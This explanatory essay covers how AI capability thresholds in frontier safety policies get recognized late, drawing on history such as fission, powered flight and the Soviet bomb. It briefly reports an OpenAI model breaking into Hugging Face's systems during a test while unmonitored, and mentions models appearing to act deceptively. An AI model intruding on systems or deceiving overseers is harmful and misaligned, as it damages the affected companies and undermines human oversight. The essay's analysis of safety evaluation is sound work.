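# Recognizing an AI capability threshold only after it has been crossed

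## What a capability threshold is and why its crossing can go unnoticed

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a policy requires stronger precautions for an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Examples include the ability to coach a person with little training through making a biological weapon and the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. Companies that build the most capable models began publishing such policies in 2023. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

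All of these rules depend on somebody noticing that a model has reached the stated level. People often notice late, usually for ordinary reasons: the testers prompted the model badly, the next round of tests was two months away, or the committee wanted a second trial. In the meantime, people may already be using the model without the precautions that the policy calls for.

### The if-then form

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties precautions to capability thresholds ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025, and that nine of these policies contained capability thresholds.

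Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the underlying promise roughly as follows. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further training if that is the only way to keep the promise. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous models next year can sign alongside people who doubt such models will ever exist. The doubters expect to do little more than run some tests.

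OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one example, although the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry when it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, enabling them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means help beyond what that person could have got from the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft to a set standard and have safeguards against misuse working before it releases the model outside the company. At Critical, where a model could for instance help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, OpenAI must halt further development until it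 has specified adequate safeguards.

Establishing the "if" is the hard part, because nobody can run the experiment that would settle it. In that experiment, as the Carnegie Endowment paper describes it, determined people without expertise would try to make and release an actual weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Developers can instead have volunteers do comparable laboratory work with a harmless organism or, much more cheaply, put exam questions to the model. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached the real threshold, and can follow them with slower studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a "holistic judgment" and sends a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The High threshold itself concerns novices and weapons, so a test score is only evidence about whether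 a model has reached it.

### Three dates

The crossing is the moment when some existing model first has the ability, whether or not anyone knows it. The first observation comes some time later, when a tester, an employee or a customer sees the model use the ability. Recognition comes when the people who must act accept that the model has crossed the threshold. The detection lag is the time from crossing to recognition.

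Even a company that is looking hard can take weeks to go from observing signs of a threshold crossing to recognizing it. Early in August 2026, OpenAI paused some work because an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, after more evidence and further tests, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the threshold. The crossing itself happened whenever a version of Astra first had the ability, not on either of those dates. The pause also shows that a company can act before full recognition. Some developers go further and use precautionary classification, which means treating a model as over a threshold because they cannot show that it is below.

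In a worse case, a different OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the chief scientist's explanation to reporters that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

The date of recognition also depends on who must accept the finding before a precaution is taken, so one crossing can have several detection lags. For a filter on the developer's own service, the developer's leadership must accept it. For a warning to hospitals or a change in the law, officials must accept it as well, and they usually do so later.

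### Five sources of delay

An ability is much easier to confirm than to rule out. Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* illustrates this with lying. If a model lies in one test out of a hundred, the testers know that it can lie, but if it lies in none, they know only that it did not lie in those hundred situations. People do sometimes treat a threshold as crossed when it has not been, for example when a model passes a test because it memorised similar problems in training. But a failed test is weak evidence of safety unless the testers gave the model every chance to pass.

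Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. It takes skilled staff and time, and it has no clear stopping point. OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single effort as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better techniques keep appearing. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out and what the model can be made to do.

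Developers also test their models only at intervals, and the schedules in METR's survey vary considerably. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. Microsoft repeats its preliminary assessment at least every six months. OpenAI ties its tests mainly to planned releases, though it can also test a model during development. If a model gains an ability just after one round of tests, the ability will go unnoticed until the next round unless someone discovers it by chance.

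A crossing may also go unnoticed because no test in use could show the ability. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) points out that most tests in use in 2024 were much easier than the dangerous task itself. Easy tests are useful while models fail them, because a model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to be able to coach someone through making a biological weapon. Once a model passes, the result no longer shows clearly whether it has the dangerous ability. Karnofsky proposes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model could pass even that and still lack the dangerous ability in the outside world, but there would be no practical way left to check, so Karnofsky would have the developer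 assume a strong possibility that the model has it. A trial with human volunteers in a laboratory takes months, and a developer that orders one only after models pass the easy tests has to wait for the result.

Someone also has to judge the results, for example by deciding how much help counts as "meaningful". Karnofsky objects that the published thresholds leave a lot of room for interpretation, which did little harm when every model was far below them but matters more as models come close. A committee that is unsure can ask for another study, which is often the right decision but delays recognition by however long the study takes.

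The last step is telling others, and a company can know about a crossing for some time before the authorities do. Under the California law, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. It must publish its risk assessments for a new model no later than the model's release. The European code requires a company to update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if the grounds for considering the risks acceptable have been seriously undermined.

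### One invented model, with dates

These delays can overlap, so adding them up overstates the lag. Suppose a developer has a model called Heron and a threshold like OpenAI's High level for biology.

On 1 March a training run produces a version of Heron that could, with the right tools, coach a novice through the work. Heron has crossed the threshold, but nobody knows it. In the next test round, on 12 April, Heron does very well on the biology questions. Its predecessor, which the developer had judged safe, did almost as well, so the result doesn't show whether Heron has crossed the threshold. The developer releases Heron on 1 May without the extra safeguards. Since 12 April its testers have been trying to elicit more of its abilities with better prompts, a search tool and a version that does not refuse. A laboratory trial with volunteers, which the developer ordered over the winter, is ready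 on 20 May. Volunteers using Heron fail at first, because the elicitation work is half done. They succeed on 10 June, which is the first time anyone observes the capability. The safety committee asks for a repeat and accepts the finding on 1 July. A government agency, which staff have been briefing since 20 June, accepts it on 15 July.

| Delay | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of tests | 1 March | 12 April | 42 |
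| Lack of a test that can show the ability | 1 March | 20 May | 80 |
| Elicitation | 12 April | 10 June | 59 |
| Judging the result | 10 June | 1 July | 21 |
| Telling others | 20 June | 15 July | 25 |

The delays total 227 days. The detection lag is 122 days for the developer and 136 for the agency. For 61 of those days, from release to the committee's decision, the public could use Heron without the safeguards the policy required, although nobody had knowingly broken a rule.

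The overlap also determines which improvements would save time. If only the laboratory trial had been ready earlier, on 1 March, the developer would have saved no time, because the elicitation work would still have finished on 10 June. If the test round and the elicitation work had both started 31 days earlier, elicitation would have finished on 10 May, but the developer would then have waited ten days for the trial and finished only three weeks earlier overall.

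### How testers put numbers on ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets testers compare models. A benchmark becomes saturated when models score so near the maximum that testers can no longer use it to tell them apart, as with Heron's biology questions.

A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The usual figure is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's measure uses about 230 tasks in about 80 families, mostly from software and research engineering, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the procedure. Each model typically tries each task eight times and either passes or fails. The analysts then fit a smooth curve, described in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, that gives the chance of success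 for each task length, and find the length at which that chance is one half. A four-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, not how long the model can work. A model with that horizon will fail some one-hour tasks and complete some that take a person a full day. The measure also has a ceiling, which METR was working to raise in January 2026.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its units mean little in themselves, but for reference, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores exactly 150 and an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, exactly 130. From September 2024 to June 2026, the best score rose by about 14 points a year, from 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini to 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. An index like this can show how fast models are improving overall, but not whether one of them could help a novice make a weapon.

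### Crossings without an exact date

Time horizons show why the date of a crossing may be unclear. The fitted curve has no step. Success at a task of any given length becomes gradually more likely from one model to the next, so somebody has to choose what success rate counts as "able". The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests that a "substantial chance" of success with a weapon could mean anything above 10 percent. Suppose a novice would succeed 4, 7 and 12 percent of the time with three successive models. The third model would cross that threshold. If the policy had set the threshold at 5 percent, the second would have crossed it, perhaps half a year earlier, even though the models were the same.

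Measurement error adds to the uncertainty about when a threshold was crossed. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a 90 percent range of 159.3 to 165.8, which spans about five and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. METR (2026) estimates that different conventions for timing the human experts could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. That is about a third of a doubling, so the date at which models reach a given horizon could shift by about a third of the doubling time. For an ability that improves gradually, it is more honest to give both the crossing date and the detection lag as ranges.

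Some thresholds are defined so that their crossing can only be confirmed later. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI labels this a lagging indicator, and it has to be one because nobody can tell in the first month whether the pace will last. OpenAI also lists a leading indicator, a research agent of superhuman ability, that could give earlier notice.

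Other thresholds are defined only in hindsight. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that developers act as if they had written their commitments some years ago. A commitment written in 2020 might have called for a pause once an AI appeared to behave deceptively, which the essay lists among the things models have since done or nearly done. The proposal guards against people's tendency to get used to each new ability and quietly move the line. But anyone who picks the line afterwards already knows which lines models have passed, and a drafter in 2020 who saw how mild the early cases were might well have changed the wording. There is also no detection lag in the ordinary sense, because no one was watching for the crossing when it happened.

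## How the arrival of nuclear fission, powered flight and the Soviet bomb was recognized

People were slow to notice new abilities long before AI. In a few cases, enough papers survive to date both the event and its recognition. In 1934 physicists in Rome split uranium nuclei but mistook the pieces for something else. Orville and Wilbur Wright flew in 1903, but most outsiders doubted their claim until 1908. The Soviet Union secretly tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the United States found out within weeks because its Air Force had been looking for such a test.

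In the table, the crossing is the first time anyone did the thing, and each lag runs from there.

| Case | Crossing | Recognition | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Spring 1934 | Chemists and physicists in Europe, December 1938 and January 1939 | More than 4½ years |
| Powered flight | 17 December 1903 | *Scientific American*, April 1906 | 2 years 4 months |
| Powered flight | 17 December 1903 | Crowds in France, August 1908 | 4 years 8 months |
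| Soviet bomb | 29 August 1949 | US Air Force scientists, 19 September 1949 | 3 weeks |
| Soviet bomb | 29 August 1949 | The public, 23 September 1949 | 25 days |

### How physicists missed fission

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into lighter ones. In the spring of 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was firing neutrons at one element after another to see which became radioactive. The heaviest element then known was uranium, number 92 in the periodic table. The group hoped that some uranium nuclei would absorb a neutron and turn into element 93.

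The uranium became radioactive in a complicated way. In his report, *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92* (1934), Fermi concentrated on a substance that lost half its activity every 13 minutes. The group mixed known elements into the dissolved uranium and tested whether a chemical reaction would separate the 13-minute substance from them. The substance separated from most of the elements from uranium down to lead, number 82, and Fermi did not test for elements below lead. Since the substance did not seem to be any of the heavy elements near uranium, he suggested that it might be element 93. He wrote that one of the supporting tests "cannot be considered as very strong", and he thought it too early for any definite account of what was happening.

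Emilio Segrè, a member of the group, described in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (1989) how an unlucky coincidence hid the mistake. He wrote that everyone expected element 93 to resemble rhenium, element 75, when in fact it resembles the rare earths. But one of the fragments produced when uranium splits is technetium, element 43, which nobody had yet isolated and which behaves very much like rhenium. So the chemists found the behaviour they had predicted for element 93, but it came from technetium, which they had not considered.

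The chemist Ida Noddack, who had discovered rhenium with her husband, suggested fission in a 1934 criticism of Fermi's chemistry. *Die Entdeckung des Rheniums und die Voraussage der Kernzertrümmerung*, a short history from the German Chemical Society, reports her experiment showing that a series of middle-weight elements also came out of solution in Fermi's chemical reaction, so the reaction did not single out element 93. She then suggested that a heavy nucleus hit by a neutron might break into "several large fragments", in Ptak's (2012) English wording. The idea looked far-fetched because the atomic number changed by only one or two in every nuclear reaction then known, and she had no theory to support it. Segrè wrote that researchers in Rome, Berlin and Paris all knew her article and that any of them could easily have discovered fission in 1935 had they grasped its importance. He found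 it equally astounding that Noddack never tested the idea herself.

Researchers missed other clues. The Rome group looked for alpha particles by putting irradiated uranium in front of a detector. They covered the uranium with thin aluminium foil to block the alpha particles it gives off naturally, but the foil also stopped the fission fragments, which would have produced enormous pulses. Segrè doubted that the group would have understood the pulses, and he had heard that a team in Zurich saw them and blamed the detector. In Paris, by July 1938, Irène Curie and Pavel Savitch had a product that behaved almost exactly like lanthanum, element 57, and was in fact lanthanum. Otto Hahn, in Berlin, thought that something must be wrong with Curie's chemistry and decided to repeat some of the work.

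Hahn and his colleague Fritz Strassmann had products of their own that they took for radium, element 88. Radium is chemically so close to barium, element 56, that chemists used barium to carry tiny amounts of radium out of a solution. Careful crystallization can still separate them, because radium concentrates in some of the crystals. In December 1938 Hahn and Strassmann tried this on their supposed radium, and the radioactivity spread evenly through the barium. They repeated the procedure with genuine radium, which concentrated as usual. When they put both in one solution, only the genuine radium concentrated.

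The product was barium, whose atoms have little more than half the mass of uranium atoms, so the uranium had split. In *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation* (1939), which the journal received on 22 December 1938, Hahn and Strassmann stated that as chemists they ought to write barium in place of radium. But they added that they could not yet bring themselves to take a step that contradicted all previous experience in nuclear physics, and that "a series of unusual coincidences" might have misled them.

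Lise Meitner, who had worked with Hahn for decades and had fled Germany that summer, received the results by letter. Over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out an explanation. The particles in a heavy nucleus move together, somewhat like those in a drop of liquid, so the nucleus can stretch until it divides. In their letter to *Nature*, *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, they remarked that physicists had considered much lighter products before but had always rejected them "for physical reasons". *Nature* received the letter on 16 January 1939 and published it on 11 February, according to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020). By then experimenters knew from the explanation what to look for. Frisch soon detected the fragments, as did many others at almost the same time. They confirmed within weeks what the best laboratories in Europe had missed for more than four years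 with similar equipment.

Fermi received a Nobel Prize in Stockholm that December, partly for "new radioactive elements produced by neutron irradiation". Some element 93 had probably formed in his uranium, but it was not what he had identified. Physicists had mistaken the products of fission for new elements, so they missed fission and celebrated a discovery that nobody had properly made.

### Why few believed the Wrights

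The Wright brothers had no doubt about what they had achieved at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903, when their best flight lasted just under a minute. According to *They Wouldn't Believe* (*Harper's Magazine*, 1955), they went home to Ohio with "a glow of pride and satisfaction" but did not expect to make a fortune. Their trials the next summer did little to impress anyone else. In June 1904 *Scientific American* reported a trial, seen by few people, in which the machine ran a hundred feet along a track, flew a short distance and dropped. Readers could correctly conclude from the report that nobody had yet built a useful aeroplane.

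By the autumn of 1905 that was no longer true. In a letter reprinted as *Recent Experiments of the Brothers Wright* (1916), the brothers listed flights of a little over 11 miles on 26 September, 15⅓ miles on 3 October and 20¾ miles on 4 October, all from a field eight miles east of Dayton. They were flying circuits and landing when they chose, or when the fuel ran out. Then they stopped flying for two and a half years, because they had no patent yet and wanted to sell the aeroplane before rivals could study it.

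The Wrights had described their flights in a letter to a French army captain, Ferdinand Ferber, and a French motoring paper had printed it. *Scientific American* responded on 13 January 1906 with *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances*, which mainly argued that if anyone had really made such flights near an American city, reporters would have found out and published the story long before. But hardly any reporters had gone to look, so their silence was weak evidence.

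The magazine changed its mind after questioning witnesses. In March the Wrights sent the Aero Club of America a statement that named 17 people who had seen them fly, and the editor wrote to all 17 with eleven questions. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch printed a digest of the answers. The witnesses put the flights in the autumn of 1905, at distances that agreed fairly well with the Wrights' own figures, and said that the machine had carried a man, attached to nothing, around a closed course. On 7 April, twelve weeks after mocking the Wrights' claims, the magazine accepted them in *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906), which did not use the word "fabled". By December it was running an editorial called *Genesis of the First Successful Aeroplane* (1906). The inquiry had required little more than letters, and the magazine could have started it months earlier.

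Most people waited to see the Wright brothers fly before believing them. Newspaper correspondents watched new flights in North Carolina in May 1908. Wilbur flew before a crowd near Le Mans in France on 8 August, and Orville flew for the US Army near Washington in September. That month the brothers published their first popular account, *The Wright Brothers' Aeroplane* (1908), in *The Century Magazine*. The editor noted that until then they had issued only "brief statements of bare accomplishments" with no explanation of how they had done it. Doubters could not check the claim on paper without an explanation, or in person without a demonstration.

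*Scientific American* was more than two years late in recognizing powered flight if that means leaving the ground under power, and about six months late if it means flying a useful distance.

### How the Air Force found the Soviet bomb

The makers of the Soviet bomb knew what they had and meant to keep it secret. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified American documents for the National Security Archive, a research organization, describes how that secrecy failed. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, assigned the Air Force to detect foreign atomic tests. An interim network was running routinely by the spring of 1949. Its aircraft carried filters that trapped dust from the air, and technicians checked them for radioactivity after the planes landed. This method works because a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere always leaves radioactive debris, which the wind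 carries across borders.

The Soviet test took place in Kazakhstan on 29 August. On 3 September a weather plane on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive material on its filters. This was the American detection network's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused all the others. To check the finding, the staff sent up more planes and gave samples to two separate laboratories. The Navy analysed rainwater that it had been collecting in Alaska and Washington since April. After a warning from the Americans, Britain sent special flights north of Scotland. Its next routine flight, due on 14 September, might have missed important evidence.

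Burr writes in a later article that on 9 September the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave President Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity. Its first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia. On 19 September the Air Force's detection office concluded that somebody had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August. A group of senior scientists that included J. Robert Oppenheimer agreed, and Truman told the public about the explosion on 23 September.

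The 111 earlier alerts took up flights and laboratory time but did no other damage, because each alert led only to further checks. The Air Force would have falsely reported a bomb 111 times if it had treated every alert as proof, but much of the debris might have been gone if it had demanded proof before sending more planes.

Another part of the government still thought the bomb was four years away. In July 1948 Hillenkoetter had told Truman, in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that a Soviet bomb was remotely possible by mid-1950 but most probable in mid-1953. The CIA's estimating office repeated the 1953 date in a paper of 20 September 1949, eleven days after Hillenkoetter's warning and three days before Truman's announcement. Burr gives several reasons for the error. Soviet security was tight, and spies inside the American bomb project had saved the Soviets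 a year or two. The CIA's agents had also learned that a plant in the Soviet zone of Germany was making distilled calcium, which is used in producing uranium metal, but the analysts were absorbed in broader questions about Soviet intentions and did not take it into account.

Hillenkoetter later told a congressional committee that the estimate had been off by "a few months". That was roughly true of the date he had called remotely possible, but the date he had called most probable was off by almost four years. The committee's chairman had the old estimates with him and read them out.

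The network also had limits. It detected explosions, and the Soviet Union must have been able to build a bomb at least slightly before it set one off. If a country had built bombs without testing them, the filters would have caught nothing. Still, a filter on a weather plane detected the Soviet test without relying on any theory of Soviet intentions, after the estimators had thought about Soviet physics for years and been wrong.

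### Yudkowsky's argument that no alarm will sound

The obvious lesson of the three cases is that people recognize a new ability late unless somebody has built a way to detect it. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew a more pessimistic conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. He argued that people will never all agree that AGI is close before it exists.

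He began with an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students answered questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Of eight groups of three real students, five never reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. The usual explanation is that each person tries to look calm, sees that the others look calm, and concludes that nothing is wrong.

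Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm breaks this deadlock even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no such signal for AGI. He thought any sign short of AGI itself would be open to argument, and people would keep feeling that it was too early to act.

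The history in Yudkowsky's essay is mostly about forecasts. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he built a machine that flew. Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he supervised one in 1942. Yudkowsky reasoned that if the people closest to the work could be so wrong, the forecasts of everybody further away would be worse, because the date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know, not the average expert.

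Yudkowsky added two pieces of evidence about AI researchers. At a conference where well-known figures were agreeing that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He also pointed to a survey of 352 researchers. One group was asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and answered 121 years. A different group was asked the same about every task, and answered 44 years. Yudkowsky took this to mean that the respondents had no real model behind their numbers. However, the first group had just answered questions about a series of harder and harder occupations and may have kept adding years to stay consistent, which would explain part of the gap.

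The essay's argument is stronger on forecasting than on recognition. Wilbur Wright's remark of 1901 shows that an inventor can misjudge what is coming, but not how quickly people notice an invention once it exists. A policy built on thresholds only requires people to notice a capability once it exists. The smoke-filled room is the part of the essay that applies to such a policy. A safety committee looking at an ambiguous test result is in a similar position to the students in that room, and each member may be waiting for someone else to look worried.

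### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI might develop, agreed in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that fear of looking frightened makes people too slow to react. She denied that they normally wait for an alarm, or that an alarm would solve the problem. She described a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a real fire alarm also rang, but the person sitting among actors stayed put. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until someone in a vest told them to go.

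In her view, concern usually builds gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another gets up to look, and a third mentions the dry grass in the next room. She thought that concern about larger dangers had grown in the same way. A few scientists worried about damage to the ozone layer and investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed their findings in 1976, and bans on the chemicals responsible followed. Concern about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, also spread from a handful of people, despite opposition from colleagues. If she is right, people can reasonably start to act at many points before an undeniable sign appears.

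Some of her evidence is thin, such as a couple of videos and a month's worth of tweets about people ignoring alarms, and she called her historical impressions tentative. Her observation that "fire alarms are built" is more useful. People leave a building when the bell rings largely because somebody decided long before, while in no danger and with no reason to feel embarrassed, what the bell would mean and who would insist that people leave. She noted that people can do the same for themselves by announcing in advance that they will go outside if the alarm rings. This is an if-then commitment, which a frontier safety framework tries to make for a whole company.

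A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where her essay was copied as *Beyond fire alarms freeing the groupstruck*, objected that this hardly refutes Yudkowsky. The commenter argued that shared alarms are expensive to set up, so they will be missing wherever nobody has paid for one, which is bad even if it is common. The Soviet bomb supports both views. The Air Force built an alarm that worked within months of going into routine service, but this took an order from the chief of staff and two years of effort, and the builders already knew from their own tests what a nuclear explosion leaves in the air.

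### Crossings that people recognized at once

Other events in the same history were recognized almost immediately. *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (2024) records that in December 1942 the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago by a team under Fermi, achieved criticality, meaning that its chain reaction sustained itself. The people in the room knew within minutes, because they had calculated in advance roughly how much uranium and graphite they would need and had counters running that would show a steadily growing number of neutrons at criticality. Fermi had missed fission in 1934, and the big difference in 1942 was that he had a theory that let him predict what success would look like.

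Because the project was secret, most of the world learned that people could release nuclear energy on a large scale only when newspapers reported the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, two years and eight months after the reactor first ran. The people at the reactor had known within minutes.

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, had no such gap. The Soviet Union launched it on 4 October 1957 and announced it straight away, and radio amateurs around the world could confirm the claim by picking up its signal as it passed overhead. The Wrights' claim was also true, but they had offered outsiders a letter, which could not be checked in the same way.

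These cases show that recognition does not always come late. It was fast when people knew what to look for and had a measurement ready, as in Chicago, and when the makers wanted the world to know and made checking easy, as with Sputnik. Either condition may be missing for an AI model. A developer may know precisely what a dangerous ability would look like in one field but only vaguely in another, and it may have commercial reasons to publicize some abilities and keep quiet about others.

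### Selection and hindsight

Three or five stories cannot show how often recognition comes late. Writers who look for examples of late recognition will find them, because a missed discovery makes a better story than one that everybody noticed immediately. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, applies such examples to AI. It covers the French academicians who denied that stones fall from the sky, the Morris worm that disabled about a tenth of the early internet in 1988, the first weeks of COVID-19, and the gene-edited babies that a Chinese scientist announced in 2018. All of them went badly, and the commentary includes no cases that went well for comparison.

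Some of the examples also concern preparedness rather than recognition. The Morris worm brought down computers in less than a day, and their administrators could hardly have missed it, but they were unprepared. A better alarm would have helped them little if they had no team to call.

Selection can also hide long delays, because an ability that nobody ever recognized does not appear in any history book. Noddack's article is famous because Hahn and Strassmann eventually found the barium. If they had given up in the autumn of 1938, the lag would have been longer, and a historian writing that winter would not have known about it.

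It is also difficult to judge people whose future we know. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers a short account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He told some groups how the war had ended, giving each a different outcome, and told others nothing. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account. People rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it happened, whether or not it really had, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. The ending they were told also affected which facts they found important. In follow-up experiments, people who were asked to answer as if they didn't know the ending could not do so, and they were largely unaware of how much it had influenced them.

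Anyone who reads about fission today knows how it turned out, like the volunteers who knew the ending, so Noddack's sentence about large fragments stands out. In 1934 it was one speculation among many, from a chemist with no physical theory, and it described a process unlike any nuclear reaction on record. Segrè mentions another chemist, Aristid von Grosse in Chicago, who pointed out the same year that element 93 might resemble a rare earth. He was also right, and far fewer people remember him. Nobody knows how many equally odd suggestions Fermi could have followed up in 1934, or how many of them led nowhere, so we can't say whether he should have tested for lighter elements.

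Documents written at the time help because the people writing them did not know the outcome. They record Fermi's hedges, Hahn and Strassmann's reluctance, and the two dates Hillenkoetter forecast. Because those dates were in writing, the committee could catch Hillenkoetter making his forecast sound more accurate a few weeks after the Soviet test.

### A survey of sudden jumps

One way to reduce the selection problem is to start from many technologies and measure how each one progressed. AI Impacts did this for 37 trends, such as the height of the tallest building, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the strength of explosives. For each record the researchers asked how many years of progress, at the earlier pace, it had delivered in one step. They called a jump of ten years or more a discontinuity, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump stand out. Grace (2020),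 in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported these counts:

| Kind of jump | Number of events |
|---|---|
| Robust, more than 100 years of progress at once | 10 |
| Robust, 10 to 100 years | 5 |
| At least 10 years, but on an unclear earlier trend | 48 |

Nuclear weapons are among the ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as strong as TNT by weight to about twice as strong. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

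The 37 trends probably contain more jumps than a random sample would, because the project went looking for jumps and, the magazine *Discover* reported, paid between $50 and $500 for good examples. The counts therefore do not give the odds that a new technology will jump. The size of a jump can also depend on how one draws the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* of the 1850s was some 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing at a steady rate. But British warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and if the *Great Eastern* belongs on that curve, it was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Grace wrote that much of the data was somewhat unreliable, though she expected the broad picture to hold.

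The survey measured how suddenly technologies improved, not how long people took to notice, but its list of ten events suggests that a sudden jump on a familiar scale may be easier to recognize than a small beginning on a new one. Several of the events drew crowds or headlines immediately. New York held a parade for the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, and a newspaper had offered a large prize for the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, which two British airmen made in 1919. People were already following these contests. The list does not include the discovery of fission or the Wrights' first flight. In 1934 nobody was keeping a record that splitting a uranium nucleus would have broken, and in 1903 an aeroplane that flew a few hundred feet could not compete with an ocean liner.

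A technology can improve gradually and then cause a sudden jump in a record. Aeroplanes grew faster every year after 1903, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic because they could not fly that far. When their range reached about 1,600 miles in 1919, the record speed suddenly rose about fourfold. The same thing happened with long-range missiles in 1957. AI Impacts (2015) puts the fastest delivery of a weapon across the Atlantic at 288 knots in 1945 and at about 10,000 knots for the Soviet R-7 rocket, a jump equal to some 500 years of progress at the old rate. Grace argued that this jump was predictable. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at thousands of knots to cross an ocean, so anyone who had followed the speed and range of rockets through the early 1950s could have seen that the record would leap once a rocket had the range.

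## Why capabilities can seem to appear suddenly

An AI model may get steadily better at the parts of a task and then, from one version to the next, start completing the whole task, which makes its test scores jump. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps are real or result from how testers score the models. The answer affects how much warning a developer can expect before a model crosses a capability threshold.

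### The claim of 2022 and the reply of 2023

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of their examples, three-digit arithmetic, the scores of small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed near zero while the computing used in training grew by several orders of magnitude. Then a version with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, did far better than chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that extending the performance curve of smaller models could not predict such abilities.

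Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. Its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be to blame, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about three times as many parameters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump usually comes from the scoring rule. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Suppose that the chance p of getting each token right rises smoothly as models grow. If an answer has L tokens and the tester gives credit only when all of them are right, the expected score is roughly p to the power L, which stays near zero through much of that growth and then climbs steeply. If the tester instead counts the wrong tokens in the same models' answers, the expected number is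 about L × (1 − p), which falls smoothly.

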